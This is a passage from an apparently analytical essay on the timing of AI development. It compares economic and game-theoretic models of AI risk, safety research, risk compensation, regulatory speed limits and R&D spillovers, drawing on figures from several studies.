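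| AI risk divided by all other risk | Break-even rise in AI risk for one year's speed-up | Effect of the speed-up if AI risk rises by 2.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.76% | Lowers total risk |
| 0.3 | 3.92% | Lowers total risk |
| 0.36 (the survey) | 3.29% | Lowers total risk |
| 1 | 1.18% | Raises total risk |
| 3 | 0.39% | Raises total risk |
| 10 | 0.12% | Raises total risk |

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, commented below the post that his own ratio was close to 10, and that under the model he therefore shouldn't speed up AI. Suppose he puts AI risk at 10 points and all other risk at 1. If AI arrives a year earlier, the other risk falls by 1/85, about 0.012 points, while AI risk rises by 2.5 per cent, or 0.25 points, which is about 21 times as much.

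With a 2.5 per cent rise, the answer changes at a ratio of 0.47, well below 10 and only a little above the survey's 0.36. Toby Ord's estimates, which McAleese used, put the risk from AI this century at 10 per cent and the risk from other dangerous future technologies at about 8 per cent, a ratio of 1.25. Combined with Beckstead's preparation example, those figures favour later AI.

The survey can't support a distinction this fine. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which could have raised the medians. The largest item apart from AI was weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, also at 5 per cent. Someone who thinks that danger negligible could cut the other risks from 14 points to about 9, or 0.106 points a year, and that change alone makes the speed-up harmful in Beckstead's example.

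### What the model leaves out

Beckstead listed many limitations, and the most serious is that nobody knows how much a year of preparation achieves. Researchers may solve the easy problems first, so that later years add little. Or they may get more done later, as AI develops and they understand it better. If advanced AI is very distant, losing a year might make no appreciable difference. Each possibility would replace 0.125 with a different number, and the survey contains no information about which is right.

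The 5 per cent estimate for AI has a related problem. Participants presumably had in mind an arrival date and an amount of safety work done by then, so their answers already include the effect that the model is supposed to vary.

The other risks are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the century. Beckstead imagines AI arriving in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, the ability to build objects atom by atom, arriving in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2049 would not reduce the risk from such manufacturing, because AI would have come first anyway. Risks from future technologies seem small now and should peak later, so assuming an even spread probably overstates the benefit of getting AI early in the century.

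Safe AI might also leave some dangers in place. For example, it could do more against biological weapons than against nuclear ones. Tomasik added that weaker AI systems built along the way might give small groups more destructive power. The speed of AI progress can also affect which country or company leads, how peaceful the world is when AI arrives, and how large the hardware overhang is. The calculation includes none of these factors. Beckstead concluded that the net effect of faster AI progress was unclear, and his numbers don't support a stronger conclusion.

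### Why McAleese put a higher value on preparation

McAleese's 2022 comparison favours delay by a wide margin when state risks are the only other danger. He estimates that a year of preparation reduces the risk from AI by one percentage point, eight times Beckstead's figure, mainly because he starts from a much higher risk. Beckstead starts from a 5 per cent chance that AI causes extinction before 2100, whereas McAleese starts from the risk if somebody built superintelligence immediately.

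McAleese reasoned that the risk might be 90 per cent or more if nobody had done any alignment work. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent assumes that humanity makes a serious effort over the century. The risk in 2022 should lie between the two, and McAleese chose 50 per cent. Assuming that the risk then falls by one percentage point a year amounts to guessing that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. He expected roughly steady progress because the easy problems would run out, offsetting the growth in the number of researchers and the relevance of their work.

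McAleese defended such loose guesses by noting that existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. That defence works when AI is compared with the state risks, which are so small that waiting 1,000 years would add only about 3 points. It barely works once the comparison includes engineered pandemics and other future technologies, because the margin falls to a factor of about 12 and a tenfold error would use up nearly all of it. With Beckstead's 0.165 points, the margin is only a factor of six. After counting these technologies, McAleese thought an extra year of delay might still help, but that getting AI sooner might reduce total risk if the other dangers are larger than AI's or growing. He would not delay for centuries, because he expected that a year of alignment research would eventually remove less risk than the other dangers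 add.

Both calculations reflect what seemed plausible at the time. McAleese wrote when GPT-3 was recent, and most of the forecasts he cited gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2040.

### Clancy's study of faster science

The same question arises for science as a whole, which makes people richer and healthier but may also help terrorists engineer viruses. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year. The pause delays a "time of perils", which Clancy dates from about 2038, when small groups can make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. It also leaves future people somewhat poorer and less healthy.

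A simplified version shows how he finds the break-even point. A parent knows that the time of perils will begin when their child is born, and could delay it by a year by pausing science. Let *d* be the extra chance of dying in each year of peril, and *U* the value of a lifetime. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the extra year costs 2*dU*. The year of science would have improved the grandchild's life by a fraction *x* through income and *y* through health. The parent should let science continue if

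2*dU* < (*x* + *y*)*U*

Clancy estimates *x* at 0.125 per cent and *y* at 0.261 per cent, which gives a break-even *d* of about 0.2 per cent a year.

His full model adds a 74-year delay before science benefits the average person, with 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world, whereas an engineered virus could spread in weeks. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends are no longer a guide. The break-even *d* falls to 0.15 per cent, or 0.13 per cent in a version with a more realistic account of health. The lower figure is about the same as losing, every year, the share of humanity lost to excess deaths from covid-19 in 2021.

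To estimate the actual danger, Clancy relied on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people made, debated and revised forecasts. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, and the rest were mostly specialists. The figures below use the more realistic health model. The last row shows how much the future beyond today's trends must be worth, in years of the present world's total welfare, before the risk of losing it outweighs the benefits of science.

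| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of dying in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of human extinction from an engineered virus | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Break-even value of the future, in years of present welfare | about 19,000 | 95 |

If the only harm is ordinary deaths, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts are both far below break-even, and faster science is worth it. If extinction is also counted, anyone who discounts future welfare by less than about 1.4 per cent a year should prefer the pause on the experts' forecasts, but that threshold falls to about 0.05 per cent on the superforecasters'.

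There were only 14 experts. Their forecasts were fairly close to the superforecasters' on the chance that an engineered pandemic kills more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2100, at about 10 per cent for the experts and 4 per cent for the superforecasters. But the yearly extinction risks that Clancy estimates from the two groups' forecasts differ more than 140-fold. The groups disagree most about extinction, the rarest event, where there is the least experience to settle the disagreement.

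Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being right. In the tournament, people who best predicted other participants' answers tended to forecast lower risks. Those most worried about AI were also more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. He also cites an older exercise in which specialists forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022. Their midpoint estimates implied 2.75 attacks and their lowest implied 1.23, but apparently only one occurred. This is weak evidence that specialists overestimate the risk, because even if 2.75 attacks were expected, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing one or none.

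He then allows an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late, and an even chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by bringing defences sooner. This leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He declines to multiply that by the value of the future because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far from experience. Whether faster science is worth the risk depends on that value, though. Giving the experts a quarter of the weight puts the break-even value of the future at about 490 years of present welfare, much closer to their figure than to the superforecasters'. Halving the extinction risk once for each of his other two doubts raises the break-even value to roughly 2,000 years.

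The result also depends on expectations about AI. If the yearly chance of upheaval is 2 per cent, present trends have a 22 per cent chance of lasting the 74 years until science brings benefits, but at 5 per cent a year that chance falls to about 2 per cent. Someone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore put much less weight on these benefits. Clancy leaves the dangers of AI out of the model because companies drive AI progress, mostly outside the academic institutions he studies.

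### Newer estimates and the question of whose lives count

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much existential risk would be acceptable in return for faster growth in consumption and well-being. It concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even when the benefits of growth have no upper limit. It also notes that an AI could take control long before it causes a catastrophe. Beckstead and McAleese both treat the danger as over once the transition has gone well, which would be a mistake if a takeover looked like success at first.

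Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence considers the life expectancy of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

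Waiting may still be better than launching at once. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces AI risk. On Bostrom's formula, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*)

If it is already lower, people now alive gain nothing by waiting. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

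| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The top row is close to McAleese's assumptions, since one point is 2 per cent of 50. On his figures a year's delay removes far more existential risk than it adds, yet here the best delay is zero. Waiting a year gives each person about 14 expected years of life through lower AI risk, plus the year itself, but the 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch takes away about 17.5 expected years. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a year of research removed 1.2 points instead of 1, some delay would be worthwhile. If people valued each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay would be about 22 years.

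Bostrom adds that no single date is best for everyone, because the old and the sick have less time to wait. If developers can test a finished system, he recommends that they launch it sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach, arguing that it leaves out future generations and misjudges what living people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent. Bostrom did say that his paper covers only part of the question. In a note with the online version, he explained that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising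 existential risk, but had set it aside and might never do it.

A rough version of that analysis only needs to replace the 2.5 per cent of people who die each year with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, which is about 0.083 per cent on the figures McAleese used. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if developers wait until AI risk has fallen to about 4 per cent. That would take about 125 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year.

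## Models of how developers respond to better safety technology

Beckstead and McAleese each estimated how much a year of safety research lowers the risk from AI, but neither accounted for how developers might respond. A company whose systems become safer can use the added safety to build a more powerful system, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. In the break-even condition *ag* > *bh*, risk compensation reduces *g*, the benefit of getting a protective technology a month sooner, and can make it negative.

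### Trading safety for performance

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive model of companies competing to build a risky technology. Each company picks a point on a curve that gives the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if no disaster happens, and so has a better chance of beating its rivals.

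A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. It also means that companies give up less safety when they raise performance, which tempts them to raise it further. According to *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, the outcome depends on how much further they can go. If fear of a disaster is holding them back, competition can cancel the whole safety gain. If they are already at a "performance boundary", where more performance would be prohibitively expensive, they cannot respond this way, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. The companies that care least about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary, so small improvements may do the most good among them.

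An invented example shows the mechanism. Two developers choose performance levels *p₁* and *p₂*. As in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a related model, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, and a disaster caused by either one ruins both. Let *S* be the quality of safety technology, and suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−(*p₁* + *p₂*)/*S*). If the prize is worth 1, the first developer's expected payoff is

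*p₁*/(*p₁* + *p₂*) × e^(−(*p₁* + *p₂*)/*S*)

When each developer responds optimally to the other, both choose a performance of *S*/2. Total performance is then *S*, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 1/e, or 37 per cent, however good the safety technology is. Now suppose neither developer's performance can exceed 1.

| Quality of safety technology (*S*) | Performance each developer chooses | Chance of avoiding disaster | Chance if both had stayed at 0.5 |
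|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% | 78% |
| 8 | 1 | 78% | 88% |

The first doubling of *S* does not improve safety. It doesn't help the developers either, since each still wins half the time. Society is better off only if it values the extra performance for its own sake. Later doublings improve safety because the developers have reached the boundary. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the original model, where total safety starts to rise only once alignment is easy enough for companies to reach the boundary. The group concludes that technical research alone may not be enough and that people also need to think about how to deploy and govern it.

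In the original model, a safety breakthrough can leave the world in more danger, but only if it works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to decide who wins. The group thinks this combination is highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out spillovers. If a safety advance also helps researchers build more capable AI, as training on human feedback did when it became a product, even careless companies will offset some of the safety gain.

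### How safety work can backfire without a race

Competition makes risk compensation worse, but it can happen with only one developer. In Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, people outside an AI lab do an amount *S* of safety work, and the lab then chooses the capability *C* of the system it deploys. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*). The lab values survival at *C* + *k* and catastrophe at zero, where *k* is the value of a world without AI. The lab does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or by deploying nothing if *S* is below *k*.

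Let *k* be 1. When *S* is 1, the lab deploys nothing and everybody survives. When *S* is 2, it deploys a system with *C* = 1, and the chance of survival falls to 61 per cent. When *S* is 4, it chooses *C* = 3, and the chance falls to 47 per cent. Safety work has made the world more dangerous because it led the lab to take a risk it would otherwise have refused. With *C* limited to 1, the chance of survival at *S* = 4 would have been 78 per cent.

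Both effects can occur, one after the other, as the history of flight suggests. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and fewer people would die in crashes. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers have little to gain from reckless flying. Trammell therefore expects the chance of survival first to fall and then to rise as safety work accumulates.

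The result depends on *k*. If the people running the lab think a world without AI is as bad as extinction, *k* is zero and safety work doesn't change the chance of survival, which stays at 37 per cent. If they think a world without AI is worse than extinction, safety work raises the chance of survival, but never above 37 per cent unless something limits *C*.

Researchers have looked for risk compensation in other fields, with mixed results. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no effect. The evidence for compensation is stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Trammell attributes the difference to how much drivers gain from recklessness. Going slightly faster makes a racing driver noticeably more likely to win but saves a commuter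 only a minute. He adds that compensation may take years to appear, because drivers notice only gradually that their cars have become safer. That is plausible, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since a study that finds no effect may simply have ended too soon.

How much better safety technology leads AI developers to take more risks depends on how much they are holding back. One commenter on Trammell's post saw no "meaningful restraint" in AI at the time. If so, safety work had little restraint to undo. Trammell mostly agreed, but thought restraint could well grow once systems offered enormous benefits at a large risk. The commenter also pointed out that much technical safety work helps people understand how dangerous AI is, which could make developers more cautious.

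### The peak of the safety tax

A safety technology also has to arrive by the time developers need it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) represents this as a graph. The horizontal axis is a technology's capability, measured by developers' total investment in capabilities so far. The vertical axis is the safety tax needed to avert the danger, defined here as the ratio of total safety investment to total capabilities investment.

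The shape of the curve depends on how long solutions to the problem last. Fire-resistant materials, for example, protect much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. In computer security, by contrast, new infrastructure keeps creating new ways to attack, so defenders have to keep spending. Most problems are a mixture of the two.

Cotton-Barratt expects a typical curve to peak in the middle. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine spending on known precautions. In between, developers must fund both precautions and the research to discover them. The curve could also have several peaks, or no peak above its long-run level if the safety research finishes early.

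Cotton-Barratt thinks existential risk from AI probably peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people have limited means of causing an existential catastrophe, and by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory of alignment. In between, AI may be able to automate capabilities research faster than safety research.

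The peak level of the required safety tax matters most for coordination, but a sudden rise is also hard to manage. Suppose developers have invested $100 billion in capabilities and $10 billion in safety, a tax of 10 per cent, and the required tax rises to 30 per cent by the time they have invested $120 billion in capabilities. To stay safe, they must raise their total safety investment to $36 billion, so $26 billion of the next $46 billion they spend, or 57 per cent, has to go to safety. If a tool halved the required tax to 15 per cent, safety would take $8 billion of the next $28 billion, or 29 per cent.

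The tool has to be ready before capability investment reaches $120 billion. If it comes later, it still saves money, but the world has already run the risk. Making it much earlier may be impossible, because some safety work can start only when systems reach a certain level of capability. A funder who wants to bring such a tool forward may therefore have only a short period in which to do it, and nobody knows when that period will start. For a problem as poorly understood as AI alignment, the safety tax that keeps risk below 1 per cent could be many times the tax that keeps it below 10 per cent. Cotton-Barratt's curves are illustrations that are not based on data. They also treat safety and capability as single quantities, so they cannot represent a tool that works well against one danger and does nothing about another.

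### Speed limits on one firm

In these models, developers decide for themselves how to use a safety gain. *Technology Speed Limits* adds a regulator. A firm scales up a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful, and cannot scale it back down. The firm learns more about the technology's effects by operating at a larger scale and by waiting, since some effects take time to appear. It knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager than society to go ahead, because it does not bear all of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

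Suppose a technology has a 70 per cent chance of being beneficial. At full scale it is worth 10 units a year to society if beneficial and −20 if harmful, and one year of waiting will reveal which it is. Launching now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit a year on average. If society waits, it gets nothing in the first year but an average of 7 units a year afterwards, since it would launch only a beneficial technology. Society should therefore wait. A firm that receives the full benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm expects 5.5 units a year from launching now. By waiting, it would give up 5.5 units in the first year and gain an extra 1.5 units a year afterwards. It would take nearly four years after the first to make up the loss, so an impatient firm will launch now.

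The paper's remedy is an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator sets a maximum scale for each date and revises it as it learns. The first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or how eager it is. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by choosing the path itself, because the firm might have no private information. The adaptive limit guarantees at least that much, because the firm stays below it only when it expects to learn something useful by waiting, and society, which is more cautious than the firm, benefits from that restraint. The second theorem is that the adaptive limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

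Both theorems still hold when people can also make a harmful technology safe over time. The best limit then depends on how quickly safety research and new laws are expected to work, so a breakthrough may justify a higher limit. But the regulator decides whether to raise it, whereas in the Trager model competing companies would have used up the margin.

The proofs assume a single firm that is never more cautious than society and a technology that nobody can reverse. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate how fast any real technology should go. A regulator who overestimates the speed of safety research will set the limit too high.

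### What a year of delay buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, simulates rules for slowing a leading AI lab. The simulation covers what he calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the lab gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capabilities research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

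The monthly danger of catastrophe, or hazard, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] e^(−*K*)

where *F* is the capability of the lab's best model and *v* the speed at which capability rises. The state hazard *h* and the step hazard *k* measure state risk and step risk at that level of capability. *K* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion.

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a regime of outside risk assessments could cut that chance to 40 per cent. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to explain the improvement, each month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. He also assumes that the lab can fall up to 12 months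 behind its full-speed schedule before a rival catches up, and each rule may use up to that much delay.

The table compares four rules. "Compute floors" reserve at least 25 per cent of computing power for safety research and about 70 per cent for customers. The "pause" moves computing power from capabilities to safety research. The "risk ceiling" caps the monthly hazard and slows the lab whenever the hazard reaches the cap. The "lag" forces the lab to do its AI research with older models. Gan adjusts each rule to use a year of lead under ten versions of safety technology. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent, so a negative figure means the rule raises it.

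| Version of safety technology | Compute floors | Pause | Risk ceiling | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Research half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | −20.8 | −6.4 |
| Research 1.5 times as productive | 68.1 | 65.5 | 60.1 | 20.3 |
| Productivity triples as AI improves | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
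| Half of knowledge carries over to the strongest models | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Research benefits from growing computing power | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 36.0 |
| A fifth of safety computing advances capabilities | 58.6 | 48.7 | −23.9 | 6.8 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after takeoff | 60.3 | 54.3 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| State hazard continues in full after takeoff | 64.3 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

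A year of lead helps most when the lab uses it for safety research early. Pausing while giving all the computing power to customers lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 6 to 17 points. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with no delay, lowers it by 7 to 44 points.

A cap on monthly risk can do harm because even a low monthly risk adds up. If safety research is weak, the lab reaches the cap early and must then advance slowly for a long time with dangerous models already running. Gan's cap allows about a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe a month, so 30 months at the cap would bring the total to 77 per cent, which is higher than the total risk at full speed. Spillovers cause a similar problem. When safety research also advances capabilities, the lab may have to cut it back to stay under the cap, which slows the build-up of protection.

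Whether a ceiling raises the risk also depends on what is held fixed when research productivity changes. In the table, full speed carries a 75 per cent risk however productive safety research is. If research is half as productive, a ceiling held at its original level uses 25 months of lead and raises the risk by 6.6 points. In an alternative version, Gan keeps the underlying dangers fixed, so the weaker research raises the risk at full speed to 94 per cent. The same ceiling then lowers the risk to 88 per cent but uses about 33 months of lead. Both versions miss the 12-month deadline by more than a year.

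### When safety research achieves nothing

In the extreme case where safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down only changes how long the lab spends at each level of capability. The compute floors then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The lag raises it more, by 16.8 points, because it adds time near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk slightly, by 4.7 points, even though the lab learns nothing from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then passes more quickly through the dangerous later stages. Many people count this buildup, called hardware overhang, as a danger of pausing. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly step hazard. If the hazard rises faster than that, the catch-up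 after a pause could raise the risk.

In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause devoted to safety is at the very start, when the existing models are not yet dangerous and the knowledge gained will make all later models safer. This differs from Bostrom's advice to move quickly until a highly capable system exists and then wait. Waiting until month 9 is better only if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, the later pause lowers the risk by only 3.1 points more than the early one (47.9 instead of 44.8).

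Governments might want to promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. The final model's state hazard, before any protection, is 57 times the risk limit, so safety knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total, and the lab has 30 months. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan's estimate, no rule can meet both limits. At 69 per cent or more, a lab could meet them by doing only safety research for a year, then following its original development path while putting all its spare computing power into safety. At 69 per cent, that would leave an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

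These thresholds stay the same when Gan starts from a 25, 10 or 5 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent and tightens the ceiling to match. They do depend on how productive safety research is, and he notes that nobody has measured its effect on the danger of catastrophe. The 8.3 per cent figure comes from a forecast about regulation, so a funder cannot use the simulation to estimate how much a real research programme would achieve.

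### Competition, evidence and common ground

In Gan's simulation, the lab follows its rule and never speeds up because technology has become safer, so there is no risk compensation. Other models suggest that this omission could matter. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan's companion paper on racing, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh found that two firms facing a shared risk of disaster race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high. A safety advance could therefore restart a race that the firms had stopped out of fear. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that cheaper computing power can make competing developers safer or less safe, depending on whether the added computing improves safety or performance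 faster.

Competition can increase investment in AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing businesses that buy access to an AI model and pay for its safety failures. They will pay more for a safer model, and competition between them generally leads its provider to invest more in safety. This argument fits everyday failures that cost a particular customer money. It is weaker for a catastrophe that harms everyone, because no single customer has much reason to pay to prevent it.

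None of this establishes how real AI companies respond to a new safety tool. The closest thing to a test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of volunteers raced each other and could develop safely or unsafely. Players who fell behind took more risks. This supports the assumption that competition tempts people to cut corners, but the experiment examined the effect of a player's position in the race, not the effect of safer technology. In *Information in risky technology races*, modellers from Trager's group advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own, and to test its assumptions.

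The models agree that better safety technology lowers risk most reliably when something else limits how far developers push capabilities. That limit is the performance boundary in the Trager model, a cap on *C* in Trammell's, the regulator's cap in *Technology Speed Limits* and the prescribed schedule in Gan's. In the two-developer example, doubling the quality of safety technology from 1 to 2 does not reduce the risk of disaster if both developers are free to adjust performance in response. If they first agree to hold performance at 0.5, the same improvement raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 24 percentage points.

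## Measurements of how far research spreads beyond its purpose

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann rejected the idea that governments could make the world safe by suppressing a few especially harmful technologies. He argued that helpful and harmful methods are closely related in every field, and that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". For example, the knowledge needed to weaken hurricanes would also be useful for climatic warfare. If he was right, differential technological development cannot work for long.

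Von Neumann, who sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission and had seen governments try to keep military science apart from open science, thought they could do so for perhaps half a decade. He thought a division of any technical field into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within a decade. He considered this far too short because he wanted lasting protection. Clancy, who quotes the passage, notes that several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon. A funder who wants one technology to arrive before another needs the separation to last only until the first is in use.

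Read this way, von Neumann's claim involves how much of a research programme's effect falls outside its purpose and how soon that happens. Researchers can try to measure both, but formal models have to assume values for them. One case in Gan's simulation, for instance, assumes that a fifth of safety computing advances capabilities.

### Medical grants and later patents

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) follows 153,076 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2005. Most of these grants have a declared purpose because they come from an institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, that is responsible for a disease or a part of the body. The study links each grant to the publications it supported, and then to the patents up to 2012 that cited those publications. It counts patents for any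 disease and after any delay, whereas earlier studies looked only for effects on the funded disease.

Citations do not prove that the grants caused the patents, since the NIH may put more money into fields that are about to flourish anyway. The researchers addressed this problem by using a quirk of the funding rules. Panels of scientists, each covering a scientific topic rather than a disease, rank applications. Each institute must fund its applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Two fields can have equally good applications near the cut-off, yet one gets more grants because of how the different panels' rankings happen to interleave.

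The study took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off. It compared the money each field received with what it would have received if half of its applications in this group had succeeded. The difference, or windfall, should have little to do with the field's promise. A windfall in one year did not predict a field's funding in the year before or after, as one would expect if windfalls were due to luck.

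By this method, an extra $10 million for a field leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two to three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that does not rely on windfalls gives 3.6 patents.

The researchers assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the most publications the patent cited. The table shows the extra patents per $10 million.

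| Method | Same disease as the grant | Different disease | Share outside the funded disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfalls | 1.4 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Simpler comparison | 2.7 | 2.3 | 46% |

Azoulay and colleagues summarise this as "fully half". The shares are approximate because the patents in each row add up to more than the overall estimate for that method. The windfall figures are also too uncertain to show which of the two groups is larger.

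Much of the spread happens because basic research serves many purposes. A study of cell division in frog embryos funded by the National Cancer Institute might help people who study how tissue regenerates. But the share also depends on how the NIH divides research among its institutes. The average patent in the study has links to seven institutes, so a patent assigned to another disease may still help with the funded one. If the NIH merged some institutes, the share outside would fall without any change in the science.

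The research took a long time to reach patents. Only 20 per cent of grants from 1980 to 1985 produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, though the figure for grants from 1991 to 1995 was on course to reach almost 40 per cent. After about 15 years, the share was over 60 per cent for the institute that covers infectious diseases but only 20 per cent for the one that covers mental health. These delays include patents for the funded disease, so they can't be used to measure how much earlier the intended use came than the others, which a sequencing argument depends on.

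The study also provides some evidence on how well funders can predict the results of research. When the researchers adjusted for the changing promise of different diseases and scientific fields, the estimated number of patents citing NIH research fell only from 2.6 to 2.5 per $10 million. One explanation they offer is that the NIH cannot tell, when it allocates the money, which fields will be most inventive. Among funded grants near the cut-off, those with better ranks did not produce significantly more publications or patents. Across all funded grants, however, Li and Agha found that better scores were associated with better results. Neither finding shows whether reviewers could have predicted which *other* disease a grant would help, which is closer to what a funder of safety research has to do.

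### Energy grants and company research

Spillovers are also large outside medicine. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms, using differences in states' policies on matching the federal money. For every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more because of spillovers, many of them in technological areas far from those the grants targeted. 40 per cent of the spillovers were outside the United States, which is a problem for a government that hopes to speed up a technology only at home.

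Publicly funded research may spread more widely than company research. Dyevre (2024) finds that other inventors cite patents from public research across a broader range of patent classes, and that these patents are more likely to open new technological fields. Openly published safety research funded by a charity will probably spread more like public research than company research.

Companies' research spreads too. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, examined 1,985 American companies with data from 1980 to 2015. A company's research can help others that use similar technology, but it can also hurt competitors by taking their customers. The researchers separated these effects by measuring how close companies are in technology and, separately, in the products they sell.

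For technology, let *Tᵢ* be the list of shares of company *i*'s patents that fall into each of 426 patent classes. The closeness of companies *i* and *j* is

*Tᵢ* · *Tⱼ* / (|*Tᵢ*| |*Tⱼ*|)

which is 1 if they have the same mix of patents and 0 if they share no class. If one company splits its patents equally between two classes and another has all its patents in one of them, their closeness is 0.71. Each company's exposure to spillovers is the total research of all other companies, weighted by closeness. The researchers also used differences in tax credits for research to help separate cause from coincidence.

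"Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?" estimates that an extra dollar of research earns society a return of 58 per cent, while the company that pays for it earns 14 per cent. The spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, after a temporary rise during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004. Companies try hard to keep the benefits of their research, so the gap suggests that even a developer with strong commercial reasons to contain its results will often fail to do so.

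### From an average to a single technology

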